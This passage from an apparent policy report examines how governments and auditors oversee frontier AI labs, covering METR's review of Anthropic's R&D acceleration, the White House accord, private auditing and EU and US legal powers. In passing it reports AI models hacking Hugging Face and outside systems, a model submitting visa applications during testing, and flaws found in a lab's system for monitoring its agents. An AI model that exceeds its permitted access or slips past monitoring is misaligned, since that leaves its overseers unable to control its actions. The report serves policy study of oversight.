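METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

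#### How METR reached its estimate

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. To answer the first question, it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR also knew when each internal model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

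The rate after October 2025 was about 1.9 times the earlier one. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Brinsa it reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

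The unreleased models made an important difference. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this argument fails once the internal models are on the chart. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

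METR combined the benchmark figures with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, and its team did not fully agree. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", whose results a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

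METR found the second question harder to answer. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

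*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a factor of 12 for staff could be consistent with a factor of two for the models. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Models improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find better methods. If the two had contributed equally in the past and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the speed of finding better methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easy discoveries have run out. This makes the staff's figure more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the result depends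 heavily on the assumptions and people often misjudge their own productivity.

#### What Anthropic removed

The material that METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Some of the redactions affect METR's most important claims. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but readers can't see its analysis. Cotra notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing.

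Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a description of the training methods that had worked best at Anthropic would help every competitor, and publishing it could speed up the process METR was investigating. But Anthropic also gained from deciding alone what to remove, and outsiders can't judge whether it removed more than it needed to. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's own judgement "much more than would be ideal".

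#### Where METR disagreed with the company

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate in the private version, which METR could read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

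The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

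Around the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The benchmark data alone can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, because the range of 1.1 to 2.9 spans it. The difference between the two versions of the August report is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on METR's estimate of the rate. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR found these omissions, which no test of a model could have revealed, by comparing a private document with a public one. California's officials, for instance, have no right to make such a comparison.

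METR still depended on Anthropic for the data. It could check whether Anthropic's figures supported the company's conclusions, but it was less likely to detect false or missing figures. After an earlier review of an Anthropic report in 2025, METR had warned that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but a government could not count on every company to act in good faith.

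### Secure rooms, technical checks and published evidence

Researchers are studying ways to give outsiders more access without leaking trade secrets or weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any procedure on a model through a controlled connection but can't copy its weights. A company can also have testers work in a secure room on its premises and sign contracts that set penalties for leaks.

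During a three-week exercise on site at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but that METR had not verified this. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that it fixed them. An exercise like this also doesn't show how well a secure room prevents leaks, which a company would want to know before letting in testers it doesn't trust.

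Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, which goes further than a short visit. Six METR staff work in the company's offices on its equipment, although Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Work inside one company is especially hard to repeat, because other scientists usually can't get in to try the same test.

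Technical verification could reduce the need for trust. A simple method is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the file of weights. If anyone changes a single number in the file, the code changes too. Testers could record the fingerprint of the model they examined, and an inspector with access to the company's servers could later check whether the model there matches it. This would detect changes to the weights after testing, but changes to filters or instructions would need separate checks because they don't alter the weights.

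Another method uses chips that keep data encrypted in memory while they process it. The company could load its secret weights and the government its secret questions, without either seeing the other's. This suits tests on nuclear or biological weapons, where the questions themselves are dangerous. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and agree in advance on what the test program may reveal.

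A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or needing a special chip. But these proofs are slow to generate. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports that its system needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. At that rate, proving 10,000 test answers one after another would take more than three months. Newer systems may be faster, but no government is publicly known to have relied on such proofs to check a frontier model.

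All three methods work on a model that the company has presented for testing. They can't reveal an unreleased model that the company never mentioned, or show whether its public description of a risk matches its private one.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether verification should come first, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and competing laboratories could learn from each other's safety work. Cotra's example is METR's report on the Hugging Face hack, which explained its methods in detail but did not include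 the prompts.

Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell well short of this standard, though not by METR's choice. Publishing everything may be impossible when the evidence concerns how to build better models faster, but a government could read such material without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to obtain the full report. In the EU, the AI Office can already request this kind of information to check compliance.

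## Can auditors hired by the laboratories replace government inspectors?

Private auditors can do part of an inspector's work, such as checking records and testing safeguards, but under the arrangements of early December 2026 they are a poor replacement for inspectors. Six companies have promised President Trump that each will hire an outside auditor by December 31. The companies will choose and pay these auditors themselves, and the promise sets no deadline for finishing an audit and gives no official the right to read it. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but after a major failure the US Congress created a public body to inspect those auditors, and no equivalent body inspects AI auditors.

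### The accord of September 29

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

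The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
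2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Including training is a real strength, since a rule about releases would have missed the models that hacked Hugging Face.

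The board committee also makes internal safety warnings harder for executives to ignore, because an internal team can report directly to directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the directors still answer to the company's owners, and the public has no seat on the committee.

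The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is a fair description, but it is also a reason to doubt that an auditor could do the job quickly.

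The accord allows its four steps to become law "over time". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17 to 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

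*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Zuckerberg had reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) also traces the idea to that dinner, citing one unnamed source. Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which contains far more detailed duties, and did not have a CAISI testing agreement in May. A short voluntary text may have been the most that all six companies would accept.

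### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. By mid-October he had instead put four officials in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

The Force began by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. This followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but they did not cite a law that would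 let them punish any of these. A company might still take the warning seriously, because the Commerce Department had found a way to take two Anthropic models offline in June.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is also to build a system through which laboratories would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could fill a gap in California's law, which does not require laboratories to report many incidents that hurt nobody. But a company that did not warn the government would break no law unless another statute required it to.

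The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control of models. Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord.

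On December 3 the Force met the six companies and agreed the accord's first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives this timetable:

| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
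| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It calls the board meeting compulsory, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" hold one.

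Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. An auditor hired that early could help improve the standards, but it would then be judging rules it had helped write.

There is also no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before any examination had begun. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a date. The two texts also describe the auditor's task differently. The accord has the auditor assess whether the company's controls work, while the December statement has the auditor "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a few tests of a finished model to permanent supervision.

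The published terms do not guarantee that the government will see an auditor's report either. Under the accord, the report goes to the board committee. The Force could ask for a copy, and a company might well agree, but the public would still depend on the company to publish it.

### What an auditor would check

A model test shows what a model does when given a task, while an audit compares a company's claims and rules with evidence from inside the company. For example, UK AISI's staff can show that a model breaks into a simulated network. An auditor would ask whether the company ran its own hacking tests when its rules required them, who read the results, and whether the safeguards it described were switched on.

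In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the company's monitoring system was not running on the tests that went wrong. Questioning the model would not have revealed this, but an auditor could have found it by comparing a list of all the training and testing runs from a given month with a list of the runs the system had monitored. This is ordinary audit work, and it requires access to complete records more than knowledge of neural networks. Judging whether the monitoring system would catch a clever model is much harder and requires specialists.

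The organisations with the most relevant experience, such as METR, are mostly small and young. Apollo Research, based in London, tested OpenAI's o1 model for deceptive behaviour before its release in 2024. Other groups specialise in hacking or biology. Nearly all of this work tested models or examined one question the company had agreed to, and none of it was a full audit of a laboratory.

Accounting and certification firms, by contrast, know how to sample records, document evidence and follow professional rules, but have much less experience with frontier models. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an accredited certifier had found the company compliant with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate shows that a company has set up suitable processes, but not whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

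The accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator", so it seems to let companies choose between the two. One company might hire specialists to attack its models for months and another might pay a consultancy to review its policies, and both could say they had kept the promise.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report therefore need to know how deep the audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits.

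An AAL-1 audit is time-limited and focuses on particular systems. It is close to the best outside assessments that laboratories allowed when the paper appeared. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's private information and take less on trust. AAL-4 is continuous and is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditor, which would make it strong enough to support a treaty between states that don't trust each other. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

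Such a scale would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough one. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, for example, used a great deal of private data but relied on the company to supply it honestly, so it was far from AAL-4. The scale's weakness is that nobody has yet shown how to reach the top level. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to confirm that the company had no hidden models or computing clusters, and current technical checks can't do that.

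The accord does not specify a minimum level. Adding one would be a simple improvement, because the government could then compare the six audits without reading every page.

### Who chooses and who pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) checked the auditors' readings. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%.

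The researchers and the state regulator then changed the rules for a random group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several rules together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Judging a frontier model is far harder than measuring smoke, which makes the result more worrying for AI, since a slanted judgement is harder to catch than an invented number.

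A government could copy the central fund fairly easily by charging each laboratory a fee. Randomly assigning auditors to laboratories would be harder, because few organisations can do the audits and some already have ties to particular laboratories.

METR has avoided the problem of fees by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But the companies still decide whether to give it access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might lose that access, which could hurt a research organisation as much as losing a fee would hurt an accounting firm.

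### Too few auditors, and too close to one movement?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concentrated on one broad question, took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. If a full audit covered ten questions of that size, auditing all six signatories once would take about 1,650 weeks of work, enough to keep 35 people busy for a year. Companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing could easily pay for that. It would be harder to find 35 people with the right skills whom the laboratories have not already hired, and to repeat the audits when the models change.

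Lawmakers are adding to the demand for audits. California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits, even though legislators are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois will require audits from 2028, and two of the bills before Congress would rely on private verification organisations.

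Many of the people who can do the work also know one another. Critics object that several evaluators come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and in which many people see AI as a leading threat to humanity. This objection dates back at least to the beginning of the US testing centre. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff opposed the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post there because they feared that his links to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government appointed him anyway. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project and which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder.

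The charge is partly that evaluators who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe will see signs of it everywhere, and partly that they will be too gentle with Anthropic, which has had staff and early investors from the same circles. An evaluator could hardly make both mistakes about the same finding, but it could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while placing too much trust in Anthropic to handle it.

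Evaluators reply that people who worried early about dangerous models were the first to learn how to test for them, so excluding these people would remove much of the available expertise. They also say that they are financially independent of the companies. METR's record gives this defence some support. In 2026 it publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, a conclusion that an organisation determined to raise the alarm would be unlikely to reach.

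These cases don't settle the matter, because METR could publish only what its agreements allowed. Having a second team with different backers repeat some of the work would be a better safeguard than checking an auditor's beliefs. Auditors could also disclose their donors, former employers and shareholdings, and wait a year or so before taking a job at a laboratory they had audited.

### What happened in financial auditing

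Public companies have hired and paid their own auditors for generations, and the collapse of the energy company Enron shows what can go wrong. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships outside the company's books. By the time Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Andersen staff had destroyed documents about the audit.

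A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but the firm had already lost its clients. Its collapse left four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies, which has made governments wary of punishing another one so severely. They could be just as cautious with AI auditors, because barring a single evaluator might leave some laboratories without a qualified one.

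The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, still let companies pay their auditors, but it made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors and banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, punish bad work and write auditing standards, which the accounting profession had previously written itself. Under the AI accord, by contrast, the companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves.

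The two arrangements compare like this:

| | Public companies' accounts | AI accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | independent directors | the company |
| Who sets the standards | public bodies, for the most part | the companies |
| Who sees the conclusion | investors and the public | a committee of the board |
| If the company ignores a serious finding | the auditor may have to alert the government | no known duty to tell anyone outside |
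| If the company dismisses the auditor | it must tell investors within four business days | no known rule |
| Who inspects the auditors | the oversight board | nobody |

The duty to alert the government would be especially useful for AI. If a financial auditor finds an illegal act that matters to the accounts, and management fails to deal with it, the auditor must tell the company's board. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. If it does not, the auditor must. A similar rule for laboratories could let auditors keep ordinary trade secrets confidential but require them to alert the government if, for example, a company went on using a model that kept escaping its controls.

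Clayton, the Force's chair, should know this system well. He led the SEC, which appoints and supervises the oversight board, from 2017 to 2020.

Public inspection alone has not made auditors reliable. In 2024 the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. The inspectors could find these failures only because they had the legal right to see the auditors' working papers and enough experts to judge them. A government that relied on private AI auditors would need the same right and the same kind of staff. It could employ fewer specialists than if it inspected every laboratory itself, but they would have to be skilled enough to notice what an auditor had missed.

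## What stops governments from using the powers they have?

As of early December 2026, the EU has the strongest legal powers over AI laboratories, but only about 40 people work in the unit that supervises the most dangerous models. The Commission is hiring, but more staff would not remove the other obstacles. Courts can narrow or cancel an order, and a government that collects model weights has to protect them from spies. Some developers are in China, where neither the US nor the EU can easily enforce its rules. Officials may also hold back because they fear American retaliation or want a local company to succeed. In the United States, most of the strong powers are still proposals, and any inspection law would have to comply with the Constitution.

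### Forty people in Brussels

The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives an official count of over 40, which Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen provided in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

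The testing bodies are also tiny next to the companies. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, or roughly $19 million a day. The last column of this table shows how long each body's funding would have paid that bill:

| Body | Staff | Funding | OpenAI's 2024 computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | over 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit (2026) | €46.5 million (2025) | 3 days |
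| UK AISI | over 100 technical staff (mid-2026) | £66 million a year (mid-2026) | 4 to 5 days |
| CAISI | no official count published | up to $10 million (March 2024) | half a day |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | no separate count for AI | no separate figure for AI | – |

The figures come from different years, so they show only roughly how large the gap is. California added AI incidents to the work of an office that also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, and left enforcement to the Attorney General, whose lawyers also enforce many other laws.

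The AI Office also loses staff to other governments. At least two moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. UK AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's funding, and was set up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to a start-up within government.

Pour Demain, a think tank, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who cites the recommendation, adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act had more staff, as well as years of experience from competition cases. The AI Office can't easily fill the gap with outside experts, because few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

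Eight think tanks repeated the call for 160 staff in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech article predicts that a team of 36 will act mainly on complaints. The conservative German MEP Axel Voss had asked for more than 200 people when the whole AI Office had about 85, roughly 30 of whom worked on the AI Act (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*).

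METR used about two and a half full-time staff to study one broad question at Anthropic for eleven weeks. At that rate, the AI Office's unit of 40 people could run 16 such studies at once if they were equally skilled and did nothing else. But the unit also has to read the frameworks, model reports and incident reports that companies send in. Requesting information takes the AI Office little work, while testing a model could occupy a large part of the unit for weeks. This may be one reason why the office has sent many questions but has not publicly ordered a test.

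More enforcement staff are coming, though probably not soon. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the Act employed 71 people between them in the summer of 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts to become available during 2027. The Associated Press report *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives the impression that 38 extra people were about to start work in August, but Politis describes job advertisements for contract staff, which suggests a longer wait.

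Some of the new staff will also take on new work. In November 2025, the Commission was already planning to hire 53 people to handle the extra supervision that the Digital Omnibus would bring (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

Letting other people report problems is a cheaper way to find them. The AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers inside AI companies, businesses that build on those companies' models, and members of the public. The office's staff still have to check each tip.

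### What the US Constitution allows

An American agency that stretched an old law to cover AI laboratories would risk losing in court. Under the major questions doctrine, judges now expect Congress to state clearly when it wants an agency to decide questions of great economic and political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the government would need new legislation to require approval of AI models. Any such law would still have to respect constitutional limits on searches, forced speech and the taking of property.

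The Fourth Amendment generally requires inspectors to get a warrant before they enter the private parts of a business without permission. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm who had turned away a workplace safety inspector. But the Court made these warrants easy to get. Inspectors don't have to suspect a crime, and a judge can approve a visit that follows a neutral plan, such as inspecting every large firm once a year.

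Inspectors can enter businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. The Supreme Court said in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel doesn't pose a clear and significant risk to the public. A frontier laboratory could pose such a risk, but hardly any federal rules apply to it, so in 2026 a court would probably require a warrant. Even in a closely regulated industry, the law must limit what inspectors may examine and when.

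Officials can demand safety records with a subpoena instead of a warrant, provided the subpoena is relevant to their work and reasonably specific. Under *Patel*, a company must also be able to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker without first paying a penalty for refusing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill looks weak on this point because it sets a fine of at least $1 million a day and provides no procedure for contesting it. Congress could fix this by giving a laboratory a few days to object before a judge, and starting the fine only if the laboratory lost and still refused.

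The same procedure could cover weights, but a laboratory would have a better objection. It could argue that officials only need to run the model, which they can do on its servers without taking a copy. If a law put government evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, it could also let them apply for an administrative warrant if a company locked them out.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow laws that make sellers disclose plain facts about a product, but they are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation.

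A law that requires laboratories to report test results, such as how many of 500 dangerous questions a model answered, is legally safer than one that requires them to publish opinions, such as whether AI threatens humanity. California's SB 53 falls between the two, because it requires companies to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that this law both forced it to speak and took its trade secrets.

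Free speech is a weak ground for refusing to hand over model weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program. The judges in that case treated code as speech when people write it to communicate ideas, but not when it only gives instructions to a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts. Still, a laboratory that gave an inspector access to its weights would not be expressing anything to the public.

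Mark and Scher think a law that classified AI research as secret would face a much greater legal risk, because a court would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect an approval system for releasing models to survive a court challenge more easily, but warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with the industry. Congress could address this by letting a regulator change technical thresholds immediately and hear objections afterwards.

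Trade secrets raise a different problem, because the Constitution treats them as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its safety data to get permission to sell pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data to assess rivals' products and to disclose some of it to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the government might have to pay for these uses, since it may not take property without just compensation.

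The result depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for information that a company marked as a trade secret, and the agency could owe compensation if it broke that guarantee. From late 1978, companies had advance notice in the law of how officials might use and disclose their data. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after that, because it had accepted the terms in return for the right to sell a hazardous product.

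An AI law could follow the 1978 approach by stating from the start which safety records officials would see, and which of those they would publish or keep confidential. But the law could not rely on this approach for everything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin farmers who had to give part of their crop to the government, the Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special favour. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides," wrote Chief Justice John Roberts. The government would therefore have a stronger case for a model that can break into a company network than for a harmless one.

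When officials test a model on the laboratory's servers, its weights stay secret and keep their value. If an agency published the weights or passed them to a rival, it could owe the laboratory billions of dollars. If spies stole them from an agency's computers, the laboratory might struggle to get any compensation, because the government had not taken its property for public use. Companies therefore have a good reason to fight any law that requires them to hand over a copy.

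### What a laboratory could argue in Europe

European law gives officials wide access to laboratories' data but limits what they may request and how they may handle it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it against hackers, delete it when they no longer need it, and respect trade secrets. A laboratory can't refuse a request just because the answer is confidential, but it can argue that the AI Office has asked for too much.

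A laboratory could challenge a measure under proportionality, a general principle of EU law that requires an authority to choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve its aim. If the AI Office demanded access to a model's weights when it could have answered the same question through an ordinary interface, the laboratory might persuade a court to cancel the demand. The AI Office could protect itself by testing through the interface first and recording what it could not find out that way, though this would add weeks to an investigation. Similarly, a court might cancel a ban on a model if a better filter would have removed the danger.

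A company that faces a fine can normally also examine the evidence in the Commission's file. This access is an important protection, but it may discourage people from supplying evidence if the company could identify them.

The European Commission has drafted procedural rules for its new cases about AI systems such as chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supports the draft's safeguards on access to the case file in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

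Appeals can last longer than a model stays on sale. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for shutting out a competitor. The EU's General Court cancelled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024, fifteen years after the fine. The AI Office therefore has to build each case as if judges will examine every step, and its staff can't test another model while they write a legal defence.

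The delay caused by an appeal matters less for an order than for a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a company ordered to withdraw a model would have to comply during the appeal unless it persuaded a judge that withdrawal would cause it serious and irreparable harm. It might win the appeal only after it had replaced the model.

### Keeping other people's secrets

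Regulators get hacked too. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the files, but it had to warn the companies that this was possible. A government collection of AI laboratories' security plans would attract the same kind of attacker.

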